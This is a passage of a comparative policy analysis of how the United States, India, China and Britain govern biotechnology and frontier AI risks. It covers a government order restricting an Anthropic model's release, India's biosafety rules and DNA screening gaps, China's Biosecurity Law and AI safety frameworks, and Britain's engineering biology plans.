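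The June 12 letter may reflect retaliation against Anthropic rather than concern about catastrophe. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with the company since February and had tried to brand it a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Retaliation would explain both facts, but not why the developer of GPT-5.6, which was on better terms with the administration, also had to limit that model's launch. Officials also seem to have tried persuading Anthropic first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Compelling a company only after it refuses a request is consistent with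 a genuine security concern, though hostility may have made officials quicker to compel.

### The case for improvisation

The evidence that the government improvised is stronger. The Action Plan supports export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to keep them from foreign rivals, but it encourages other countries to use American models. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for new models, and the department then imposed one under a different law. A Biden rule would have controlled exports of model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. That rule would not have solved the problem in June, because Fable's users never received the weights. Still, officials had removed one of the few legal instruments written for AI models, and they later had to rely on a regulation about military intelligence.

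As part of the response, CAISI tested Anthropic's new safeguards, which was close to its intended role under the plan. The government had also helped test the earlier safeguards before launch. But officials had no agreed consequence for a bad result. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country has no trusted, standard way to evaluate the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds problems. Officials fall back on emergency export controls and private pressure. A rule could instead have let them order a particular safeguard, limit the riskiest functions, or give a company a week to make repairs.

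The advantage of improvising is speed. Anthropic's models were offline within hours of the letter, while the gene synthesis policy came 15 months late. If a model turned out to give ordinary criminals the means to shut down a power grid, few people would want the government to wait for public comments on a draft regulation. But Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticizes Trump's approach for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, told CyberScoop that the episode shows "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Developers cannot prepare for a standard they have not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

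The method also depended on Anthropic running the models on its own computers. If Fable had been an open-weight model, which the Action Plan encourages, people around the world would already have had copies, and a letter to the developer would have changed little.

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. He describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. A statute could also correct the June order's narrow scope by requiring tests for biological misuse and loss of control, including for developers unwilling to volunteer.

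## India's biotechnology and AI strategies

India has had binding safety rules for genetic engineering research since 1989. They cover private as well as public laboratories, while comparable American rules still cover only institutions that take federal money. But Indian officials wrote their rules to prevent accidents, and the department that reviews the riskiest experiments is also responsible for growing the industry. In their growth plans, officials use "biosecurity" mostly to mean readiness for epidemics.

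### The growth plans

The Department of Biotechnology's *National Biotechnology Development Strategy [2020-2025]* is a draft from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The department, part of India's science ministry, has promoted biotechnology since 1986. It wanted the country's bioeconomy to reach $150 billion by 2025, up from $63 billion in the 2019-20 financial year. Most of the draft concerns training, start-ups, manufacturing and research on topics such as drug resistance and crops that can survive a hotter climate.

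The last chapter lists 14 policy measures. They include a national network of biosecurity and biosafety facilities to prepare for a "future epidemic/pandemic", a surveillance system for pathogens in people and animals, and a policy on the ethics and use of synthetic biology. That last policy could have dealt with misuse, but the drafters did not give its contents. The term "dual-use" does not appear. The Indian Biosafety Knowledge Portal, the website where scientists apply for biosafety approval, is one of the tools for carrying out these measures. The drafters describe its purpose only as "ease of doing business". That is the benefit they wanted to advertise, but a convenient website can also improve safety if more laboratories apply and regulators can see which have not.

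The Department of Biotechnology later adopted a final strategy for 2021 to 2025. A Japanese government agency translated it as *国家バイオテクノロジー開発戦略（2021-2025年）* (2021) and dates it to April 2021. It has the same subtitle as the draft, about a bioeconomy driven by knowledge and innovation. Officials may have changed individual measures before adopting it, so the draft shows what the department proposed but not necessarily what it adopted.

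In 2024 the government approved the Department of Biotechnology's *BioE3 Policy* on biomanufacturing, which uses engineered cells to make products such as enzymes, proteins and medicines. The three Es stand for economy, environment and employment. The policy says that regulatory reform should "maintain the same stringency" while getting products to market faster. It also promises better coordination between ministries, with "seamless integration of biosafety and biosecurity considerations", but attaches no measure, responsible body or deadline to that promise.

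Regulators can review applications faster without lowering their standards if most of the delay is waiting time. The department's main review committee now meets every two weeks, although its terms of reference require only monthly meetings, and the department says this has cut approval times significantly. Once the queue is gone, regulators can only speed up further by hiring more reviewers or examining each application less closely.

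The newest plan is the *Roadmap for Building India as a Leading BioEconomy Powerhouse by 2035*, published in July 2026 by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. It values the bioeconomy at $195.3 billion in 2025, well above the draft strategy's target, and aims for $691 billion by 2035. One of its six proposed national missions, the One Health Grid, covers biosecurity and diseases that pass from animals to people. The grid would combine data from hospitals, farms, wildlife and sewage, and link 23 high-containment laboratories to district response teams. It would help defend against an attack by detecting engineered pathogens as well as natural ones, but only after they had spread.

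The term "dual-use" appears once in the roadmap, in a list of threats to the industry. The entry, "apprehensions over dual-use technologies", comes between disputes over intellectual property and the loss of talented staff. The concern seems to be that foreign fears of misuse will hurt Indian companies, rather than that misuse will hurt people.

They note that China "explicitly integrates biosecurity governance" with its industrial aims, but do not recommend that India do the same. They also leave out the section on biological risk when they summarize President Biden's 2022 biotechnology order, and describe the order as current policy 16 months after President Trump revoked it. Three of the six lead contributors worked in the industry, two for its trade association, the Association of Biotechnology Led Enterprises (ABLE), and one for the drug company Biocon. That may help explain the emphasis,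 although the other three worked for NITI Aayog.

### Oversight under the 1989 Rules

The environment ministry issued the 1989 Rules under the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986. They cover research on genetically engineered organisms and the manufacture, import and release of these organisms, as well as hazardous microbes that are not engineered. The Department of Biotechnology lists six authorities that implement the rules.

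| Authority | Where it sits | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Department of Biotechnology | Recommends safety regulations |
| Institutional biosafety committees | Every institution handling these organisms | Check experiments on site |
| Review Committee on Genetic Manipulation | Department of Biotechnology | Reviews high-risk research |
| Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee | Environment ministry | Appraises large-scale use and release |
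| State coordination committees | State governments | Inspect, investigate and punish |
| District committees | Districts that need one | Monitor sites and plan for emergencies |

A company that wants to alter a dangerous bacterium starts with its own institutional committee. The members are the head of the institution, scientists who do this kind of work, a doctor and a department nominee. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, this committee can approve low-risk experiments but must send riskier ones to the review committee. If the company later wants to grow the bacterium on an industrial scale or release it, the proposal goes to the appraisal committee in the environment ministry, which can also take punitive action under the 1986 act.

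The department therefore has a promoter-regulator conflict. It funds biotechnology research and supports companies, but it also houses the committee that reviews high-risk experiments. The other seats on that committee belong to India's medical, agricultural and industrial research councils, which have research programs of their own. Proposals to release an organism get a more independent check, because the environment ministry reviews them and has no duty to grow the industry. In February 2010 it imposed a moratorium on a genetically modified eggplant whose release its own committee had recommended four months earlier. But a dangerous pathogen would pose a threat in the laboratory, before anyone asked for permission to release it.

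A seat on the committee does not prove that anyone has been lenient. The Department of Biotechnology's *Biosafety Regulation* describes a substantial system and reports that the review committee has certified 47 laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The committee can also set procedures restricting or prohibiting the production, sale, import and use of hazardous organisms.

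Enforcement has been weaker. *Laboratory Biosafety in India* (Ajaykumar, 2024) describes how Navbharat Seeds, a company in Gujarat, sold a genetically modified cotton without seeking approval from the national biosafety authorities. The state had registered the variety as an ordinary pest-resistant hybrid, and national regulators learned that it was genetically modified only in 2001, when bollworms damaged most of the state's cotton. Ajaykumar also found only two reported cases of infections caught in Indian high-containment laboratories. He suspects that staff underreport infections because they distrust the reporting system and fear a reprimand, though the low number could also reflect good practice.

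### The regulator that Parliament did not create

For two decades, officials have considered separating the promotion of biotechnology from its regulation. In 2005 a task force under the scientist R. A. Mashelkar recommended an independent national regulator for biotechnology. On April 22, 2013, the science minister introduced a bill to create one, the Biotechnology Regulatory Authority of India. According to PRS Legislative Research, which analyzes bills for Indian legislators, scientific experts would have assessed each product in several stages, and a new tribunal would have heard appeals.

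Kavitha Kuruganti, who campaigned on farming for a network of more than 400 organizations, objected that the bill would make it harder to restrain the industry. In *Can a regulator be a promoter?*, she complained that the bill's stated aim was to "promote" the safe use of biotechnology and that a "promotional ministry" would house the regulator. Five technical experts, two of them part-time, would take over decisions from a committee drawn from several ministries. She wanted a biosafety bill from the environment ministry instead.

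V. Ram Kaundinya, who chaired the agricultural arm of ABLE, gave the industry's answer in an interview with Sood, *BRAI will benefit both private and public sectors*. Kaundinya argued that a conflict of interest arises only when the person or agency handling a case gains an undue advantage from it. That definition would cover an official who took a bribe, but not an honest one who gave companies the benefit of the doubt after a career spent helping them. Kaundinya also argued that the choice of ministry did not matter as long as the ministry understood the science, but feared that under the environment ministry, civil society groups would use their access to curtail the bill. If campaigners can influence a regulator through a sympathetic ministry, companies can too, so the choice of ministry does matter.

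Kuruganti's case has a weakness too. Kuruganti compared the new authority with the environment ministry's appraisal committee, which it would have displaced. But the committee that reviewed laboratory research already sat inside the department promoting biotechnology, so a statutory authority might have been more independent in reviewing that research, even under the science ministry.

The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved, and nobody had reintroduced it by April 2024. It also went against a Supreme Court ruling that technical members may not outnumber judges, since its tribunal would have had five technical members and one judge. The old system stayed in place, along with the conflict inside the department.

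Even if the bill had passed, it might have done little about dual-use risk. The authority would have certified products as safe for their "intended use", a test that does not address whether someone could turn them into weapons. The public debate was about genetically modified food, farmers' rights and access to company data. Members of a parliamentary committee on agriculture came closer to addressing dual-use risk in 2012, when they said that biotechnology was too narrow a subject and asked for an "all encompassing" biosafety authority, which the government did not create.

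### Weapons law and synthetic DNA

Outside its growth plans, India does have some legal defenses against the deliberate misuse of biology. Rau's IAS's *Strengthening India's Biosecurity Framework*, a briefing for civil service candidates, describes the main ones. A 2005 act on weapons of mass destruction makes biological weapons a crime. India has also joined the Biological Weapons Convention and the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials that could help someone make such weapons. These measures bind private individuals and companies.

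These laws are designed to stop people who set out to build a weapon or ship the ingredients abroad. Scientists doing legitimate research that others could misuse, like the Australian mousepox team, would not be breaking them. The same briefing notes that India does not require anyone to assess research for potential misuse. *Blurred lines* (Anand, 2025), an article for the International Bar Association, adds that the government used old laws to enforce COVID-19 lockdowns but made no structural change to its oversight of dual-use research.

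Indian scientists have at least discussed dual-use research. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025) describes an online meeting in December 2024 that introduced 66 laboratory scientists and experts to WHO guidance on the subject. The meeting did not oblige anyone to follow the guidance, but reviewers would need this kind of training if the government created such an obligation.

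The gap is easiest to see in the trade in synthetic DNA. Under the rules, the review committee issues permits for importing genes, DNA fragments and disease-causing agents for research, but it only takes note, through the institutional committees, of material that laboratories buy commercially. Sarawagi and Namdeo's *Governing the code of life* reports on a workshop in Bengaluru in February 2026 that examined what happens in practice. Most Indian suppliers distribute DNA made in the United States or China, often without applying the manufacturer's safety standards. The manufacturer may screen an order before shipping it, but nobody in India then checks who uses the DNA or why. No Indian company belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group for screening.

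Participants wanted to start with the institutional biosafety committees, which could confirm that a customer is a real researcher with a reason to order a particular sequence. This would be cheap because the committees already exist, but they meet only once or twice a year, and their members are used to preventing accidents rather than spotting people with bad intentions. Members would need training, and the committees would need a way to answer queries between meetings so that scientists don't wait months for a routine order.

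The participants could not agree on how to divide responsibility among the foreign manufacturer, the Indian distributor and the final user, but they recommended that the government make screening a condition of selling DNA in India. That would go further than the American policy of November 2026, which does not cover purely private sales. They also suggested that funders require grant holders to use suppliers that screen, which would not need a new law.

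### AI policy

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology both promotes AI and leads its oversight, an arrangement similar to the one in biotechnology. It runs the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024 to pay for computing power, data, training and start-ups. India's AI Safety Institute is part of the mission. The ministry also published the country's AI governance guidelines in November 2025.

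Officials were more direct about misuse in the AI guidelines than in the biotechnology plans. *Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier* (Sarawagi and Namdeo, 2026) reports that the guidelines treat AI as a dual-use technology that matters for national security. Ministries, sector regulators and standards bodies are supposed to take part, with support from an AI Governance Group, an expert committee on technology and policy, and the safety institute. The guidelines also endorse "compliance by design", which means building safeguards into high-risk models from the start.

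Sarawagi and Namdeo, who work at the Indian Institute of Science, think this leaves room for a policy on AI and biological weapons, but their proposals suggest that much of that policy is still missing. They want India to add biosecurity specialists to the expert committee and develop its own ability to test AI models for biological threats. They also criticize reliance on voluntary norms and call for enforceable controls. A month after the guidelines came out, Anand wrote that India had no rules specific to the use of AI in biotechnology research.

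The government is promoting the use of AI in biotechnology. Under the BioE3 policy, "Bio-AI Hubs" will apply AI to genetic data and help design microbes for industry. In its 2026 roadmap, NITI Aayog proposes a network of automated laboratories, open to start-ups and universities, where AI systems would design organisms and robots would build and test them. Its recommendations for the network include no checks on users or on what they design. The government's own guidelines had called AI a dual-use technology eight months earlier, so the omission is some, though not strong, evidence that the government underweighted the risk by its own standard. The evidence is limited because the guidelines applied a general label and did not assess how likely or how serious an AI-assisted attack would be.

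There is less evidence on alignment risk. The medical research council's 2023 guidelines on AI in healthcare require a human to make all important clinical decisions. This protects patients from faulty advice, but it would not help if a system pursued its own aims in a setting without a doctor. None of the measures Sarawagi and Namdeo describe deals specifically with loss of control, but their subject is biosecurity, so the omission does not show that officials have ignored the danger.

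In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The series had begun in Britain in 2023 as a summit on AI safety, and the new name suited India, which wanted to discuss who benefits from AI as well as who might suffer from it. The new name is poor evidence that India neglects risk, because a summit cannot bind developers whatever it is called.

### The development case for growth first

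Supporters of rapid growth can point to the pandemic, when India developed its own vaccines and supplied much of the developing world. According to the draft biotechnology strategy, companies also scaled up to about 1.5 million test kits a day. In a chapter on the cost of inaction, NITI Aayog warns that a slower India would depend on other countries for vaccines, treatments, food and biodefense. This is the best argument for putting growth first because it is also about safety. A country that cannot make vaccines has to wait for other countries to supply them, whether the pandemic is natural or engineered.

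The industry also employs more than 3.3 million people, and the roadmap projects over 30 million jobs by 2035, though the growth forecasts behind that figure come from the industry's own association. Slow approval does harm that rarely makes the news. A new biological medicine takes about 900 days on average to approve, compared with 500 in similar countries, and patients who die waiting for a useful drug are as much victims of policy as those who die after an accident. When the Carnegie Endowment examined the system, agricultural products typically needed three to five years, and some took more than ten. Investors had avoided young companies partly because of these delays.

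Officials also have limited time and money. Sarawagi and Namdeo observe that policymakers in most countries see AI-assisted biological attacks as a future problem and deal with more urgent ones first. That can be a reasonable choice for a government with hundreds of millions of poor citizens, as it can for the African governments with AI strategies. The roadmap also projects that 46% of the value in 2035 will come from fuels, plastics, enzymes and other industrial products, which have little to do with dangerous pathogens.

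But the industry has grown by nearly 18% a year over the past four years under the existing rules, so regulation cannot have held it back much overall. Crops are an exception, since cotton was the only genetically modified crop that Indian farmers could legally grow when Carnegie wrote. The delays that companies complain about come from overlapping approvals for medicines and crops, and the government could shorten these delays without loosening control over dangerous research. Checking who orders synthetic DNA would not delay the review of a new drug.

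Some safety measures might also help Indian exporters. Participants in the Bengaluru workshop argued that foreign partners would prefer suppliers they trust, and advised presenting screening to the government as a commercial advantage. NITI Aayog has proposed a growth fund of about $5.8 billion for biotechnology companies over the decade to 2035. The government could make the use of screened DNA a condition of this money too, which would extend the requirement to many private start-ups and cost a tiny fraction of what the fund does.

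## China's biotechnology and AI plans

In 2020 China passed a law on biological risks that applies to private companies and individuals as well as publicly funded laboratories. Two years later, its economic planners included a full chapter on biosecurity in their strategy for growing the bioeconomy. China's written policy is more comprehensive than that of either the United States or India. But Chinese authorities publish little about how they enforce the law, and some of the law's heaviest fines protect genetic resources rather than public health. In AI, officials write openly about humans losing control of advanced systems, but they have not required developers to take specific steps to prevent it.

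### The 2022 bioeconomy plan

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), published the country's first five-year plan for the bioeconomy in May 2022. The plan, *“十四五”生物经济发展规划* (2022), aims to raise the industry's share of the economy and greatly increase the number of companies with annual revenue above 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion). It sets no target for the industry's total size, although Caixin's *China Launches First ‘Bioeconomy’ Five-Year Plan* (2022) reported a goal of 22 trillion yuan ($3.3 trillion). Most of the plan covers new medicines, better seeds, biofuels and the research behind them.

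Biosecurity is one of the plan's four priority fields, and its chapter fills about three and a half of the 29 pages. Most of the chapter is about epidemics, with measures on disease surveillance, hospitals, border checks and emergency stockpiles. In the one paragraph on research, the planners want officials to trace important equipment and special biological agents, and to strictly assess the risks of experiments with dangerous microbes. They also call for ethics reviews and moral education for scientists. They do not mention weapons, terrorism or misuse. The plan has seven lists of specific projects, on subjects such as seeds and medical technology, but none is in the biosecurity chapter.

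China's biotechnology planners had some reason to leave misuse out, because the Biosecurity Law already covered it. They list controlling risk among their basic principles and promise to carry out the law. The 2012 US National Bioeconomy Blueprint also left security to other documents, but most of those it cited were not binding.

### The Biosecurity Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the permanent body of China's legislature, passed the Biosecurity Law (*中华人民共和国生物安全法*) in 2020, and it took effect on April 15, 2021. The Chinese term *shengwu anquan* can mean both biosafety and biosecurity, and lawmakers used it more broadly still, to cover epidemics, biotechnology research, pathogen laboratories, genetic resources, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes, bioterrorism and biological weapons.

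The research rules apply regardless of who funds the work. The law divides biotechnology research into three levels of risk. Only organizations legally established in China may do research in the top two levels. They must get approval for each project or register it, and must also assess the risks and prepare an emergency plan. Individuals may not buy listed equipment or biological agents, or run a pathogen laboratory. The law also bans making or possessing biological weapons, or helping others get them. A privately funded Chinese start-up that wanted to make a virus more transmissible would have to classify the experiment first and would probably need approval.

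The Communist Party's National Security Commission makes the main decisions. Below it, the National Health Commission leads a group of ministries and military bodies that coordinate the work (Zhang 2026, *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*). Each ministry supervises its own field, so the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees biotechnology research. It also serves as the office of the Party commission that sets national science strategy. This creates a conflict between promoting and regulating research like the one in India's Department of Biotechnology, but in China a security body sits above the ministry.

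One of the two events that shaped China's Biosecurity Law came in November 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced that his team had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later jailed He for practicing medicine illegally. Zhang thinks the case exposed weak legal limits on researchers and poor awareness of ethics. The government prepared several new measures in 2019, including the Biosecurity Law, which lawmakers first reviewed that October.

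COVID-19 then made the bill urgent. NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a record of the law's passage, shows that the legislature had put the bill in Category III of its five-year agenda, for bills that need more study. A special agenda on public health moved it to Category I, and it passed in October 2020, a year after the first draft. The gene-editing case had its clearest effect on criminal law, where lawmakers made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos. Neither He's experiment nor the official response to COVID-19 concerned an attempt to cause harm, which may be why the law is more detailed about outbreaks and unauthorized work than about legitimate research that other people could misuse.

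### Penalties and enforcement

The table gives the fines for organizations in the text that lawmakers adopted in 2020. Ten million yuan is about $1.4 million.

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited biotechnology research | 1 million to 10 million yuan |
| Collection of Chinese human genetic resources by a foreign organization | 1 million to 10 million yuan |
| Collection of human genetic resources without approval | 500,000 to 5 million yuan |
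| Breach of national safety rules for biotechnology research | 20,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to 2 million in serious cases |
| Unapproved experiments on highly dangerous microbes | None specified |

If a scientist does prohibited research, officials can also ban them from the field for ten years to life. But a high-level laboratory that experiments on a deadly virus without approval gets a warning and must stop the work and destroy or hand over the virus. Its managers lose their jobs only if the disease spreads or the experiment has other serious consequences. Other laws may add punishments, including prison. Judging by the fines alone, lawmakers considered collecting blood samples without permission more serious than that experiment.

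The enforcement known to outsiders fits the same pattern. The most serious incidents since 2020 that Zhang found were cases of people smuggling pregnant women's blood samples. Courts decided these cases in 2025 under a new crime of smuggling human genetic material. Zhang found no severe laboratory leak or repeat of the gene-editing scandal.

This is encouraging, but outsiders cannot verify it. High-level laboratories must inspect themselves and submit the results online, and no law requires the authorities to publish detailed findings. The armed forces follow separate rules from the Central Military Commission, and some biosecurity information is a state secret. The law also requires regular national risk assessments but does not require officials to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government underweights a risk.

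Oversight of dual-use research is especially hard to judge. Most of the rules Zhang discusses under that heading concern stem cells, gene therapy and embryo editing. They protect patients and ethical standards, but they would not have dealt with the mousepox paper. Rules from 2017 put work with highly pathogenic microbes in the highest-risk group. The government proposed a stronger regulation in 2019, but Zhang does not list it among the measures adopted through 2025. The national ethics committee has issued guidelines on topics such as genome editing and brain-computer interfaces, but Zhang lists none on making pathogens more transmissible.

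Zhang concludes that ethical supervision "mainly relies on self-discipline". The Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* similarly criticizes the law's opening chapters for telling agencies to create systems and standards without specifying what those should be. Export controls are more concrete. Since 2002, China has regulated exports of pathogens, toxins and related equipment that could help someone make biological weapons, and it now requires licenses for listed items.

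### The AI growth plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the country's first national AI strategy in July 2017. Its goals were for China to have initial laws, ethical norms and an ability to assess and control AI's dangers by 2025, and to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council issued the "AI Plus" policy, which focuses on spreading the use of AI across the economy. Its target is more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

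The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, repeats parts of AI Plus nearly word for word. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes the plan as the first with substantial content on AI safety, although the previous one mentioned it briefly. The drafters want to manage risk throughout the life of an AI system, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but their only examples of harm are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. They also support "exploring pathways" toward artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work, without naming loss of control as a danger.

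A five-year plan has to cover subjects as varied as pensions and forests, so a list of AI catastrophes would look out of place in it. The plan's general wording could also support stricter rules later, but for now officials could satisfy that wording by improving their response to deepfakes.

### The safety frameworks

Chinese officials discuss catastrophe mainly in a series of technical frameworks. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI. That framework already covered loss of human control and the danger that AI would make biological and chemical weapons easier to build. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the 2025 revision showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse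 of open-source models.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and warns that its speed and direction could exceed what people can predict and control. One of the framework's five principles includes preventing loss of control, and a long appendix covers the risks of AI agents. This is far more direct than anything in the American AI Action Plan, but the framework also calls AI development the "first priority".

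The frameworks are voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer think the 2025 version could preview binding rules, and China has often moved from technical guidance to regulation. So far, the standards that followed have focused on more familiar problems. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, and that later guidelines for AI emergencies only briefly mentioned the dangers of the most advanced models.

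TC260 has since created a working group on AI safety. At its first meeting in March 2026, the group's chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. Zhou also directs the Shanghai AI Lab, which builds AI models. The group therefore has a chair who understands the technology, but a developer is leading work on standards for developers.

Officials have been slower to connect AI with biological weapons. One recent government white paper warned about AI and dual-use chemicals, but its section on biology did not mention AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* suggests that the drafters may simply have wanted to publicize China's diplomatic work on chemical safety, since other official bodies had already raised the biological danger. It also reports that the AI regulator had warned about that danger by September 2026. The 2022 bioeconomy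 plan calls for workstations in which machine learning designs biological parts and automated equipment builds and tests them. Like India's proposal for automated laboratories, the plan requires no checks on the workstations' users or designs.

### Duties on AI developers

China still had no general AI law in early November 2026, but the government planned to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The news came from a press conference held by the NDRC, the agency behind the bioeconomy plan. Lawmakers had revised the Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, but AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in the added clause. On November 6 the legislature ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization (People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)), but an agreement between governments does not by itself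 set testing requirements for developers.

Since 2023, binding rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to respect "core socialist values". If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms. A model's ability to help someone design a pathogen does not trigger these additional requirements. Regulators could change this without a new law. *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that they could ask companies to include biological weapons in the self-assessments they already submit.

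A developer may also have to pay for harm its AI causes. The Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion under which a provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, according to the official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Liability gives companies a reason to control AI agents that could delete a customer's files or spend their money. It offers much less protection against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for one and the victims might never reach a court.

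Open models raise the same difficulty in China as in the United States. TC260 has warned about their abuse, but in March 2026 Premier Li Qiang praised Chinese models for leading the world's open-source community and promised that community more support. In October the government introduced export controls on AI, though Concordia AI concluded that these would not end open releases.

### What "security" protects

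China shows that a government can promote a technology strongly and still pass binding laws on its dangers. Lawmakers passed the Biosecurity Law, which also supports the biotechnology industry, before the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) issued its bioeconomy plan. The NDRC built the plan around the law, and nothing suggests that the planners saw the rules as an obstacle to their targets.

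China's Biosecurity Law serves public safety in its rules on dangerous microbes, outbreaks and weapons. The purpose of its rules on genetic resources is less clear. The law declares national sovereignty over these resources and prohibits foreign organizations from collecting human genetic material in China. Safety is one argument for these rules, since some specialists fear that genetic data could help someone design a weapon against a particular population. But the rules also keep valuable medical data in China and guarantee Chinese scientists a part in international projects, which is closer to industrial policy.

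Both fields are subject to political control. The Biosecurity Law puts the Party in charge of biosecurity, allows only the authorities to make major announcements and lets the police punish people who spread false information about biological risks. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for "false" comments after he warned colleagues about a new illness. A law that discourages such warnings could make an epidemic worse. But lawmakers also made it an offense for hospitals and disease-control bodies to conceal or delay reports of an outbreak, and gave everyone the right to report a threat to biosecurity. Which rules matter more depends on how local officials behave in the first days of an outbreak, when they have the most to fear from bad news.

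China's binding AI rules protect political order and individual users much more than they guard against catastrophe. Officials can write such rules quickly when they want to. They published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025 and final rules four months later, including a ban on virtual partners for minors, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reported. The regulator has warned about losing control of AI since 2024 but has not created a binding duty to prevent it. It may be waiting until it knows what to require, because nobody has a reliable test for whether an advanced system will stay under control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) suggests another reason, which is that most Chinese policymakers regard AI as powerful but governable.

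## Britain's engineering biology and AI plans

British officials have discussed the misuse of biology in their growth plans since 2012, and British law on dangerous organisms applies to both public and private laboratories. A government institute has tested the most capable AI models since 2023. But DNA screening and AI model testing, two of the newer safeguards, depend on companies' consent. In the second half of 2026, ministers were still deciding whether to make screening compulsory, and no statute gave officials a right to test an AI model.

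### The 2012 roadmap

In 2011 a panel of scientists, companies and funding bodies began planning how Britain could profit from synthetic biology, the design of biological parts and systems. The business department had asked for the plan, and Lionel Clarke, a Shell employee, chaired the panel, which was called the UK Synthetic Biology Roadmap Coordination Group. Its plan, *A synthetic biology roadmap for the UK*, appeared in July 2012, three months after President Obama's bioeconomy plan.

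Unlike the American drafters, who had declared misuse outside their scope, the British panel discussed it in a chapter on responsible innovation. The panel defined the dual-use dilemma and acknowledged that some people who intend harm "pay no heed" to regulations. It wrote that extra measures might be necessary for such people and that numerous studies had considered them, but it proposed none. Its five recommendations were for research centers, a skilled community, investment, a leading international role and a leadership council. The panel wanted a plan for the centers by autumn 2012 and three council meetings a year, but it set no task or date for preventing misuse.

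The panel mostly used "responsible" to mean acceptable to the public. In workshops for a 2010 public dialogue, people were enthusiastic about the science but feared misuse and wondered who would control it. The panel, which included several social scientists, warned that officials could not win acceptance by reassuring people and would have to give them real influence over the research. Such influence has democratic value, but it would do little to stop someone from ordering the parts of a virus.

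In January 2013 the science minister said public bodies were spending more than £90 million on synthetic biology research and commercialization, according to the Institute for Manufacturing's *The future of synthetic biology in the UK*.

Existing rules already required anyone genetically modifying organisms in a laboratory to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and to get its consent for higher-risk work. The executive does not fund biotechnology, so it does not have the conflicting aims of India's Department of Biotechnology. However, it mainly assesses whether an experiment could accidentally harm people or the environment. The research council for biology asked grant applicants to consider how others might misuse their work, and withheld funding until it had resolved any concerns. Like the American NIH, the council was policing research that it also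 wanted to promote.

### The vision and the security strategy

In 2023, the UK government published both a security strategy and a growth plan for biology. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments, leads the strategy, and a designated minister reports to Parliament. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) followed in December with the growth plan, the *National vision for engineering biology*, in which ministers promised £2 billion over ten years.

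The National Vision for Engineering Biology calls the field a "dual-use technology" that needs "sensible, proportionate precautions". It summarizes the security strategy and lists five sets of binding rules on pathogens and modified organisms. These include laws with criminal penalties, whereas the footnotes on misuse in the 2012 American plan mostly cite advice. The vision's only new step against misuse was to examine the case for screening DNA orders.

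The drafters also defended responsible innovation on commercial grounds, saying that public confidence would attract companies, talent and investment. They proposed "explanation and reassurance" for safe applications, an approach the 2012 panel had considered inadequate. Responsible innovation and reassurance can conflict, because an official who wants to reassure the public has a reason to say less about weapons.

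| Document | Treatment of misuse | Duties | Money | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, 2012 | Discussed, but absent from the recommendations | None new | None for misuse | None for misuse |
| Security strategy, 2023 | One of three kinds of threat | Departments must deliver; a minister reports to Parliament | Large sums followed | Resilience by 2030 |
| Vision, 2023 | Named, with existing laws listed | Examine the case for screening | £2 billion for the field; none set aside for misuse | World leader in responsible innovation by 2030 |
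| Screening guidance, 2024 | Main subject | Voluntary steps for sellers and users | None | None |

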